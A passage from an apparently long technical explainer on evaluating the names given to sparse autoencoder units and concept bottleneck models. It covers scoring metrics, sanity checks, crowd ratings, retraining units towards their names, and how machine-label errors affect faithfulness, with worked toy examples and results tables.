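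This test is the only part of the original evidence that counts a silent unit as an error. The units did slightly worse than CLIP alone, which is reasonable for an SAE trained on other images without attribute labels. But the test is weak evidence about the names that appear in explanations, because it replaced the vocabulary, removed the worst units and tuned the thresholds. It also averages over photographs, so it doesn't show which names are wrong. A 2025 replication, covered in the next section, found names that did not match their units.

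### Weaker activations

Testing a name only on the images that activate a neuron most would be enough if weaker activations were unimportant or meant less of the same thing. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, checked both assumptions for ResNet-50, an image classifier. They switched off each neuron and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on ImageNet's validation images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the set, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

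One of their neurons responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Anyone who named it from its strongest images would call it "snow". A photo of a dog on a lawn would then appear to contain a little snow, although the neuron is responding to the dog. A second neuron responds to birds throughout its range, but to different types of bird at different strengths, so the name "bird" would still fit the weaker images, while a more specific name might not.

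Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead. They might describe the snow neuron as 3 × snow + 1 × dog. To find the weights, they use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each concept is to be in each image, then fit the weighted sum to the neuron's activations over their whole range. The description predicts the neuron's activation on every image, which is easy to check, but it is harder to read in an explanation that already lists several units.

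These were ordinary neurons. SAE units, by contrast, are silent on most inputs and usually mix fewer concepts, so the strongest images should account for more of their effect. But weak activations can still add up. If a unit activates at 5 on 100 images and at 0.5 on 3,000 others, the 3,000 weak images, which no rater would have seen, account for three quarters of its total activation and therefore of its contributions over the dataset.

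### Which scores accept a wrong name

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores by taking units with a known or well-matched concept and damaging the concept's labels in two ways. The missing labels test deletes half of the labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

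The experiments covered 18 scores on vision and language models, including units from CBMs. For some of these scores, the table gives the percentage of units on which the score fell noticeably.

| Score | Fell when the name became too narrow | Fell when the name became too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
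| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, with half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The zero in the first row reflects a problem with rating only the strongest images. These ratings measure recall, the share of strong images that show the concept, and adding labels to other images can't lower that share, however many raters there are.

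Most of the other failures happen because concepts are rare. Accuracy is the share of images on which the name and the unit agree, so when the concept is usually absent and the unit rarely fires, they agree on nearly every image. For the made-up unit above, "striped" has an accuracy of 91.2%. "Submarine" would have 98.8% if the set contained no submarines, because the unit fires on only 125 images. Training makes SAE units fire rarely, so scores with this weakness are especially unsuitable for them.

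Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and they found that cosine similarity, despite passing, is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

A second check used neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. It measured how reliably each metric ranked a neuron's correct names above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result and about 0 for guessing. Correlation did best at 0.88, while F1 and IoU both reached 0.81 and recall reached 0.67. However, final-layer neurons are easier to name than most units because training gave each of them a labelled concept.

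### Generated images

CoSy, which Laura Kopf and colleagues published in 2024, tests a name without labeled images. A text-to-image model generates pictures of whatever the name describes, and the researcher compares the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is based on the difference between the average activations. The other is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph.

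This would catch the mistake in "striped". Most pictures of striped shirts, flags and tigers would not activate the unit, so the average would be low. But, like the similar check by Ji and colleagues, CoSy is poor at catching names that are too narrow. Suppose a unit responds at strength 3 to each of 100 zebras in a set of 10,000 images and to nothing else. "Zebra" then scores 3 − 0 = 3. "Zebra facing left" covers only half of the zebras but scores 3 − 150/9,950, or 2.985, which is half a percent lower.

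In the sanity checks, removing half of a concept's labels lowered the difference between averages for only 59.8% of units and the probability score for only 52.8%. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from using generated pictures at all. The prompt provides labels for the generated pictures, but nobody has checked the ordinary photographs for the same concept, so the labels are always incomplete.

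Researchers could test a name both by rating how well it fits the unit's strongest images and by checking whether pictures generated from it activate the unit, because the ratings can miss names that are too broad and the generated pictures can miss names that are too narrow. If a unit responds to zebras, "striped" fits its strongest images, but generated pictures of other striped things would not activate it. Pictures generated from "zebra facing left" would activate it, but the name would get a poor rating if some of the strongest images show zebras facing right.

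### Human ratings over the whole range

Scoring a name by correlation over all inputs requires labeling every input. UC San Diego's *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), from the same group, estimates that this would cost about $600 for one name and 50,000 images, and presents a way to do it for $2.16.

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a name and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept. The team correlated the raters' answers with the unit's activations. Picking the images at random would have wasted most of the money, because if a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none of them. Instead, the team drew images more often when they seemed likely to affect the correlation, based on the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. To correct for this, an image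 that was ten times as likely to be drawn counted a tenth as much.

Raters also made mistakes about 23% of the time in the team's trial. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that for rare concepts even a small error rate produces more false positives than true positives. At 23%, one rater checking all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 that show the concept and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

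The team therefore combined three ratings per image using Bayes' rule. Suppose the starting probability that the concept is present is 5%. Three yes ratings multiply the odds by (0.77/0.23)³, or about 37.5, which raises the probability to 66%. Two yes ratings and one no raise it only to 15%, although a majority vote would have counted the concept as present.

The main study tested names from five methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers and cost $2,160. Linear Explanations, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, did best even when limited to one concept per neuron. The team attributes this to its being the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments, and another method based on language models did no better than simpler ones such as CLIP-Dissect. The team attributes this to the uneven quality of these methods' descriptions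 and to a focus on strong activations, which made the descriptions too specific.

Even the best method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. A perfect name wouldn't reach 1, because raters can only say whether a concept is present, while activations vary in strength. If a unit had a strength of 1 on half of the images with a rare concept and 3 on the other half, the correct name would have a correlation of about 0.89. The best method's 0.2 is far below that, and also below the 0.32 that "striped" would get in the made-up example, with the unit counted only as active or silent.

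The ranking is less certain than the low scores. The group that ran the study also developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The top-ranked version of Linear Explanations used a SigLIP model to choose its names, and the study used SigLIP to pick images and set the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule, which could favour names that SigLIP scores highly. When the team used the same starting probability for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

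The neurons also came from ordinary classifiers. An agent like MAIA may do better on SAE units, whose strongest images should be a better guide to the other images that activate them. Still, AnyBottle's detailed names came from an open-source version of MAIA, and the study gives no reason to trust a name more because it is detailed.

Having people test a name costs $2.16, roughly a hundred times what it costs to have GPT-4.1 write one, so testing all 8,192 units in a Discover-then-Name bottleneck would cost about $17,700. In a UC San Diego study, using SigLIP alone in place of people gave only about 15% more error. That makes it practical to screen a whole dictionary automatically and pay people to check the units a classifier relies on most. However, SigLIP may make some of the same mistakes as CLIP and so approve wrong names that CLIP chose.

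### Detection and fuzzing scores for text

Researchers who work on language models usually score names with another language model. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two widely used versions in 2024. In detection, the scoring model reads a name and a shuffled set of passages, and predicts which passages the unit is active on. In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens on which the unit is active. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5 when the unit is active on half of the passages.

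With that even split, the score amounts to balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and on silent inputs. For the zebra unit, "striped" would be right on 96% of the active images and 91% of the silent ones, an average of 0.94. "Zebra" would be right on 80% and 100%, an average of 0.90. "Striped" scores higher despite being the worse name because the 880 striped images that leave the unit silent are a small fraction of the 9,875 silent images. Using silent examples that closely resemble the active ones would make it harder for a broad name to pass the test.

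A low score may mean that the name is bad or that the unit has no pattern a sentence could capture. Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scoring a one-sentence description makes it hard to separate the quality of the description from how interpretable the unit is.

A 2026 forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, shows how hard it is to separate the two. It compares three methods of labelling 40 random units from an SAE trained on Gemma 3 27B, an open language model. One method gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the five passages that activated the unit most. The other two gave it a separate tool's text descriptions of Gemma's internal activations on those passages. A newer Claude model then scored the labels on the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation.

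All three methods scored close to chance on both detection and fuzzing. A third test compared the meaning of each label with the passages. About 40% of the labels were closer in meaning to passages that didn't activate the unit than to passages that did.

For one unit, the methods produced quite different labels. One described words about Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace, plus common function words in instructions for using it. Another was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". The three passages that activated the unit most strongly were about making money on Redbubble. The fourth looked like the questions page of a shop selling honey, which fits only the second label. Neither label fitted the seventh passage, a software release note, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

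The experiment was small, and its author suspects that either the labelling or the scoring was faulty. The scores are far from the 0.90 that Korznikov and colleagues measured for trained SAEs with a similar test, and the two studies differed in model, SAE and choice of passages. Still, anyone who reads past the Redbubble unit's first three passages can see, without any score, that both of its labels fail.

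### Auditing names against the evidence

A check that takes less work is to have a second model judge whether a name fits the examples it came from. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) did this in *Gated Concept Adapters* for a text classifier whose prediction passes through a set of learned units. The model learns the units along with the task, so they are not task-agnostic, but their names come afterwards. Two language models propose a name from the phrases and examples that activate a unit most and from phrases at the opposite end of its range. A third model decides on the final name.

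The audit covered 100 names for each of three tasks: detecting emotions, sorting news by topic and detecting toxic comments. An automated auditor received each name and its evidence, but no information about the classifier's labels. It scored from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. To pass the strict standard, a name needed at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity. The team ran the audit three times and accepted a name if it passed at least twice.

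Overall, 65.0% of the names passed the strict standard, and 71.3% passed a looser one that required less coherence and had no specificity requirement. Toxicity had the lowest strict pass rate, 62%, and agreement among the three runs was also lowest on that task. Ranjbar and colleagues say the evidence in that task often mixes mentions of identity, context and abusive language.

About a third of the names failed, even though the test was easy. The auditor was given the same kind of evidence as the naming models, so it could not detect whether a unit fails to activate on most things its name covers, or what the unit does at weaker activations. A unit named "striped" would probably pass if its evidence were a page of zebras. The auditor, also a language model, may accept the same loose associations as the models that proposed the name.

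Some names failed because they were too narrow. One unit was named "Oil", though its examples also covered welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse. Other names contradicted most of the evidence, such as "Politics" for a unit that responded mainly to sports scores and injuries.

Several names failed because they described text from the wrong end of the unit's activation range. These units can have negative activations, and a unit may respond to different kinds of text at each end. The name "Rock Beats" came from a phrase about the game rock, paper, scissors that appeared mainly at the opposite end from the unit's main evidence, which was words of welcome, agreement and thanks. In the toxicity model, one name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", although the unit's main evidence was crude sexual language and the identity-related text was mostly at the other end. A moderator who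 saw that name beside a deleted comment could easily accuse its writer of the wrong offence.

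## Retraining units so that they fit their names

When a name doesn't fit its unit, one can look for a better name or change the unit to fit the name. Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) changed the units in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*. They had repeated the experiments of Rao and colleagues and found that the core ideas worked, but less well than the original paper reported. Explanations use the names of the units that are active on an image, and many of these units did not match their names.

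By February 2025 only about 68% of the image links in CC3M still worked, and Byrman and colleagues used a tenth of Places365 to save computing, so their replication was not exact. These differences might explain some of the lower scores, but they are less likely to explain the bad names, since raters in the original study also found names with low cosines less accurate.

There is some reason to think an SAE unit represents something the backbone learned, because the SAE used it to reconstruct the backbone's activations. The more the unit is retrained to match a word, the weaker that reason becomes.

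### Pulling dictionary vectors towards words

Byrman and colleagues added 30 epochs of fine-tuning, with an extra term in the SAE's loss that pulls each dictionary vector towards the CLIP text vector of the unit's name. The cosine coefficient sets the strength of this pull. With a coefficient of 1, the average cosine between dictionary vectors and names ends up close to 1. They judged 0.0001 to be the best value, which gave an average cosine of about 0.54, well above the usual cosine between a photograph and its own caption.

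In a user study, the fine-tuned units were more interpretable than the originals, and the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy fell slightly.

The toy suspension-bridge unit from the naming step shows the effect of pulling a unit towards its name. Its dictionary vector was (0.8, 0.6, 0), on axes for bridges, hanging cables and towns, and its name was "bridge", with the text vector (0.96, 0, 0.28). Moving the unit halfway towards the word and rescaling it to unit length gives (0.94, 0.32, 0.15). The cosine with "bridge" rises from 0.77 to 0.94, so the name fits better. But the hanging-cables component falls by almost half, and the unit gains a small town component that comes from the word and not from any image.

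Pulling the unit all the way to its name would turn it into the text vector for "bridge". Rao and colleagues' second "bridge" unit, the one for arch bridges, would get the same vector, so the SAE would have two copies of one concept instead of two concepts. If every unit were pulled this far, the dictionary would be a list of word vectors, much like SpLiCE's, and could no longer include units for unusual directions. This is presumably why the best coefficient was so small.

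The method also takes the name as its target, so it can't correct a bad name. If "lisbon" was only the nearest available word for a unit that detects a suspension bridge, fine-tuning makes the unit more like Lisbon. Because the method pulls the dictionary vector toward the name, a "dog" unit that doesn't activate on poodles could move very close to the word "dog" and still miss them, unless the encoder happens to change too.

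*VASAE* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains an SAE so that its dictionary vectors lie near the model's own token vectors, which gives each unit a token as a built-in name. It measures the share of units that lie close enough to some token and the share of the vocabulary that has at least one such unit. For a sentence in which someone introduces themselves, the names in GPT-2 small, an older language model, include "name", "am", "'m", "fan" and "fans". These are recognisably on topic, but a token like "'m" is not very informative.

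### Training a new layer on machine labels

De Santis and colleagues go further and drop the SAE units from the final model, because the units' names are hard to validate. In their Mechanistic CBM, GPT-4.1 names the units and then labels images for each name. A new layer on the frozen backbone learns to predict those labels and replaces the SAE layer as the bottleneck.

The labelling works as follows for each concept.

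1. Take the images on which the SAE unit's activation is in the top 5% of its active range, up to 500. If there are fewer than 500, take the 500 strongest, or all the active images if the unit has fewer than that.
2. Add the same number of images on which the unit is silent. Half are random and half are the ones most similar to the active images.
3. Arrange the images in grids of 25 that mix active and silent ones. Send GPT-4.1 each grid with the concept's name and a second grid showing the unit's 25 strongest images, and ask whether the concept is present in each picture.

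Labelling images in grids is much cheaper than labelling them singly, and slightly less accurate. It cost $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model. At the same price per image, labelling all 1.3 million training images for every concept would have cost around $480,000. To keep labelling affordable, De Santis and colleagues also kept their SAEs to at most four times the width of the backbone layer, which limited discovery.

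Each image is then marked 1, 0 or "not labelled" for each concept. The training loss for the new layer skips the unlabelled pairs, so an image can be used to train the layer on "white wingbars" without being treated as having or lacking a "hooked beak".

GPT-4.1's labels give each concept a record to check the unit against, which discovered units otherwise lack, but the SAE unit's activations determine which images are labelled. The made-up "striped" unit responds to 100 zebras, 20 other striped things and 5 things without stripes, and is silent on 9,875 images, 880 of which show striped things. GPT-4.1 would label all 125 active images and 125 silent ones. If it labels them perfectly and 6 of the silent images show stripes, the new layer has 126 positive examples, of which 100 are zebras. It will probably learn a somewhat broader concept than the SAE unit had, but the training images still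 lean heavily towards zebras. The reference grid could make this worse. If its 25 pictures are all zebras, GPT-4.1 might treat "striped" as meaning zebras and mark the concept absent in images of tigers.

De Santis and colleagues also labelled test images and measured ROC-AUC to see how well the layer had learned its concepts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a unit scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. They compared their model with a version of VLG-CBM, a 2024 method in which a language model writes the concept list and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase, finds the concepts in the images.

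| Images | Mechanistic CBM, average | Worst tenth of concepts | VLG-CBM version, average | Worst tenth of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 90.0% | 79.1% | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| Skin lesions | 80.6% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.9% | 78.4% | not run | not run |

(Running the detector over ImageNet would have taken about 300 days of graphics-card time.)

The gap on birds is large, but each method is scored on its own concepts against its own labels. The two models also differ in who wrote the concept list, which system did the labelling and how the images were chosen. De Santis and colleagues expect concepts taken from the backbone to be easier for a layer on that backbone to learn, which is reasonable. They also say Grounding DINO may be a worse annotator than GPT-4.1, especially on medical images, and that they can't measure this without true labels.

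They say that a high score shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. In the zebra example, a unit that still responded only to zebras would rank the 100 zebras above every unstriped image and tie the other 26 striped images with the unstriped ones. Its ROC-AUC for "striped" would be about 90%, even with perfect labels. If GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on the test images as on the training images, the score would be even higher.

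### Which label errors do harm

Machine labels contain errors, and some kinds of error matter much more than others. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when a layer trained on imperfect labels still learns the intended concept. The analysis covers layers that compute a weighted sum of the backbone's activations and are trained with a standard loss.

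For such a layer, training stops changing the weight from backbone neuron j when

average of (prediction − machine label) × aⱼ = 0

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and the average runs over the images. With true labels, the same weight would need

average of (prediction − true label) × aⱼ = 0

Subtracting one from the other shows that the layer satisfies both only if

average of (machine label − true label) × aⱼ = 0

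for every neuron. The labels can meet this condition by being right. They can also meet it by being wrong in ways that have nothing to do with what the backbone detects.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of an annotator that marks "boat" whenever it sees water. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 200 show a boat on water, 300 show empty water and 500 show land, and that one neuron outputs 1 for water and 0 otherwise. The label is wrong by 1 on the 300 photographs of empty water, so the average in the condition is 0.3. The layer will agree perfectly with its labels, but it will have learned to detect water under the name "boat".

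Now suppose the annotator recognizes boats, but a quarter of its labels are flipped at random. The average label is then 0.75 for photographs with a boat and 0.25 for those without. Strictly speaking, this also breaks the condition, because a flip can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so the errors depend on whether there is a boat. But the flips mostly push the scores towards the middle, and photographs with boats still get the highest scores.

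Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The backbone had learned to identify objects in pictures containing several, and the new task was to classify pictures of a single object into 36 classes. They trained concept layers on four sets of labels and put two classifiers on top of each layer, one trained as usual and one that applied the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. The second classifier makes no errors if the concept scores match their names.

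| Source of the concept labels | Agreement with those labels | Agreement with the true concepts | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (an image model, used here with text) | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifiers were practically perfect in every case, so task accuracy can't show here whether the names are true. Agreement with the training labels is also a poor guide. The layer trained on flipped labels agreed with them only 75% of the time, because random flips can't be predicted, but it was right about the concepts 98% of the time. The layer trained on CLIP's labels agreed with its labels more often but was right about the concepts far less often. A score like the ROC-AUC on GPT-4.1's labels measures agreement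 with the training labels, not whether the layer is right about the concepts.

In Grounding DINO's row, the layer is right about 85% of concepts but scores only 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. This is probably because each picture has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent and a unit that nearly always outputs "absent" is usually right. The detector had trouble finding these concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural photographs, which look very different from geometric shapes on a white background. It did label "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, and faithfulness is preserved for concepts like those.

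Elements is therefore a hard case for the annotators, and 4% should not be expected on photographs. The pattern of errors does carry over. All three annotators' mistakes correlated with particular backbone neurons, while random flips showed almost no such correlation.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest choosing between annotators by the size of the correlation. By that standard Grounding DINO was the best of the three, with an average of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but its bottleneck did by far the worst under the correct rule. The differences in correlation are small, and the correlation has to be considered together with how many labels are wrong. Measuring either one requires true concept labels, which people who use machine annotators usually don't have.

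Training on correct labels can also fail if the labelled images are the wrong kind. A layer that the team trained on correctly labelled abstract patterns got 98% of concepts right on similar patterns but 77% on the pictures of objects, and the correct rule reached 21%. The learned classifier again reached 100%.

Retraining a task-agnostic bottleneck's units once, on general web images, would keep it reusable, but the units might stop fitting their names on an unfamiliar task. Mechanistic CBM avoids this problem by labelling the task's own images, but has to repeat the labelling for every task. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no concept labels. They trained a simple classifier on the backbone's activations to distinguish the images used to train the concept layer from the new task's images. The easier this was, the more the concept layer's errors grew on the new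 images (correlation above 0.9).

### How well foundation models label real concepts

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with ground-truth labels on three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer renderings of simple objects, labelled with 42 concepts such as colours and shapes. CelebA contains celebrity faces with 39 concepts, and CUB contains bird photographs with 112. The machine labels came from CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, a multimodal language model. All three models used the datasets' own concept lists, so bad phrases written by a language model could not explain any disagreement with the ground truth.

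In this table, precision is the share of an annotator's labels that match the ground truth, and recall is the share of the true labels that the annotator found, both averaged over concepts.

| Annotator | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
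| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was excellent on birds and poor on rendered shapes, although colours and shapes are much simpler concepts than bill types. Debole and colleagues suspect that the kind of image is the cause. The annotators' training data surely included "red" and "cube", but probably not in images that look like these. Someone who checked a detector on bird photographs would have no warning that it might do poorly on an unusual kind of image.

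They then trained CBMs on the machine labels. On Shapes3d, where the task was to spot a red pill, Label-free CBM had a task F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of an ordinary CBM trained on true concept labels, but its concept score was 0.31, against 0.99. On CelebA, where the task was to predict the celebrity's gender, Label-free CBM did better than the ordinary CBM on the task, 0.99 to 0.95, but worse on concepts, 0.41 to 0.75. The concept score is an average area under the ROC curve, and values below 0.5 would normally mean worse than guessing, so I would not read much into the exact numbers, though it is clear enough that the ordinary CBM did better on concepts.

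On birds, the results were more mixed. The CBM trained on Grounding DINO's labels had a concept score of 0.79, not far below the ordinary CBM's 0.91, but a task score of 0.60 against 0.69. Label-free CBM almost matched the ordinary CBM on the task, at 0.68, but had a concept score of 0.25. Choosing between Label-free CBM and the Grounding DINO model by task score would therefore favor Label-free CBM, even though its concept names were much less accurate.

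Debole and colleagues left out larger annotators because of their cost and did not test GPT-4.1. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, so using them is the simplest way to satisfy Schmalwasser and colleagues' condition. The remaining mistakes are likely to be systematic, such as confusing a lesion with the skin around it, and labelling more images does not average them out.

### Replacing only the weakest units

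Instead of relabelling everything, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the better half of an SAE unchanged and train new units only for concepts it lacks.

They began with an SAE of 65,536 units, trained on ImageNet activations from a CLIP image encoder, and gave each unit two scores. The interpretability score is CLIP-Dissect's measure of how well the unit's activations match the name CLIP-Dissect gave it. The steerability score tests whether the unit can produce its concept. They set the unit to a fixed value while LLaVA processed a blank white image, asked LLaVA for a one-word description, and compared that word with the unit's name. The "dishwasher" unit made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher", but the "file cabinet" unit made it answer "Fax".

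Only 18.8% of the units were above average on both scores, and 36.3% were below average on both. The 18.8% is weaker evidence against the SAE than it seems, because the cut-off is the average of the same units. If the two scores were unrelated and each split the units in half, 25% would be above average on both, however good the SAE was.

The SAE also lacked concepts that a user might want. Kulkarni and colleagues counted a concept as present if CLIP-Dissect chose it as the name of at least one unit. By this count, the SAE covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 73% of a list of 4,729 concepts written for ImageNet, the dataset the SAE was trained on. Some of the missing concepts may have a unit named with a synonym, since each unit gets only one name.

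Their method, the Concept Bottleneck SAE, has four steps.

1. Add each unit's two scores together, keep the 30,000 units with the highest totals and delete the rest.
2. Freeze the kept units, so that no later training can change them.
3. Take the user's list of concepts, cross out those that a kept unit already has as its name, and create one new unit for each of the others.
4. Train the new units on three objectives in turn.

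The first objective is to rebuild the activation from the kept and new units together, which makes up for what the deletion lost. The second trains the new units' encoder to match CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits the image. The third trains their dictionary vectors so that adding a unit's vector to an activation also makes the encoder detect that concept. To do this, the rebuilt activation is fed back through the encoder, and the vectors are trained to make the resulting concept scores match CLIP's too. Each reconstruction can use at most five of the new units.

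| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, all units | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Finished SAE, all units | 0.244 | 0.261 |

(Steerability here is from a variant of the test in which every other unit is set to zero.)

Most of the gain in average interpretability came from deleting the weak units, which raised it from 0.154 to 0.238. Adding the new units raised it only to 0.244. The new units were the most interpretable group, but they worked less well for steering LLaVA than the kept units did.

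The retrained units score high on interpretability partly because of how Kulkarni and colleagues trained and tested them. One CLIP model supplied the training targets, and CLIP-Dissect then scored the units with another. The scoring model was larger, which makes the test fairer, but two CLIP models probably share many mistakes. If both detect a boat wherever there is water, the "boat" unit learns to detect water and still scores well.

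Still, freezing limits this problem because the kept units remain as the SAE discovered them, and only the new ones depend on CLIP's labels. In principle, an explanation could mark which group each name belongs to, so that readers could treat the two groups differently.

Deletion is the method's weak point, because both scores depend on the unit's name. In an appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues list as a limitation that they rely on CLIP-Dissect to name units accurately. For example, CLIP-Dissect might give the name "cable" to a unit that responds reliably to suspension bridges. Turning the unit up would make LLaVA answer "bridge", which matches "cable" poorly, so the unit would lose points for steerability and might be deleted. If "suspension bridge" were on the user's list, the method would then train a new unit for it on CLIP's labels, even though the SAE had already found one.

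## The classifier on top, and information that leaks past the names

Once the units have names, a final classifier turns their activations into a prediction. The classifier is just a table of weights, one for each pair of unit and class. The score for class r is

s_r = b_r + w₁ᵣz₁ + w₂ᵣz₂ + … 

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the units' activations, w₁ᵣ is the weight from the first unit to class r, and b_r is a constant for the class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In Discover-then-Name, Rao and colleagues trained the weights to minimise

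loss = average of −log(probability of the right class) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

The second term pushes weights to exactly zero unless they earn their keep, which is why people call the classifier sparse.

### A decision over four concepts

The explanation for the crosswalk photograph listed four contributions, each an activation times a weight. The activations and weights below are invented to match those contributions. The competing class, "downtown", is also invented.

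| Unit | Activation | Weight to "crosswalk" | Contribution | Weight to "downtown" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| street | 2.1 | 0.6 | +1.26 | 0.8 | +1.68 |
| intersection | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| chinatown | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.70 | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| sunlight | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.19 | | 2.58 |

If both constants are zero, "crosswalk" gets a probability of 65%. The "street" unit contributes most to its total, but adds 0.42 more to "downtown". "Crosswalk" wins because of "intersection" and, oddly, "sunlight". On an overcast day, the "crosswalk" total would drop to 2.71 and its probability to 53%.

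The photograph adds −log 0.65, or 0.43, to the loss. With λ at 0.01, the six non-zero weights add a penalty of 0.039. Setting the "sunlight" weight to zero would reduce that penalty by 0.004 but raise the loss on this photograph to 0.63. Sunlight probably helps little in recognizing crosswalks. If the weight helped that little on the other training images, the reduction in penalty would outweigh the increase in loss, and "sunlight" would drop off the list.

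Some CBMs, including Mechanistic CBM, rescale each concept's score to an average of zero before the classifier uses it. Scores can then be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. De Santis and colleagues label these contributions with the word "NOT". For a great grey shrike, a version of VLG-CBM gave "NOT red shoulders" +1.8 and "NOT large black spider" +0.88. The first label means that the score for "red shoulders" was below the dataset's average, which is weaker than saying the bird had no red shoulders. SAE activations are never negative, so they don't produce these labels unless they are rescaled.

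### Accuracy with the whole dictionary

Rao and colleagues compared their shared bottleneck with methods that use concepts chosen for each task, and with a plain linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. (CDM is another CBM from 2023 that needs no concept labels. The smaller backbone is CLIP's ResNet-50 and the larger one is its ViT-B/16.)

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet, larger backbone |
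|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no bottleneck | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% | 79.5% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | not reported | 87.9% | 69.1% | 78.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% | 75.4% |
| CLIP zero-shot | 59.6% | 38.7% | 75.6% | 41.6% | 68.6% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on ImageNet and not at all on Places365, so a readable model need not be much less accurate. These results are very weak evidence about the names, though, because the design of an SAE makes such small losses likely whatever the units are called.

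Suppose the plain linear classifier scores a class by taking the dot product of its own weights, v, with CLIP's vector. Applied to the SAE's rebuilt vector, â = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …, it gives

v·â = z₁(v·p₁) + z₂(v·p₂) + …

This is already a classifier on the SAE's units, with v·p₁ as the weight of the first unit. So if the SAE rebuilds CLIP's vectors well, some set of weights on its units does about as well as the plain classifier. This doesn't depend on the names, so shuffling all 8,192 of them at random would leave the accuracy at 72.9%.

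### How leakage differs from a wrong name

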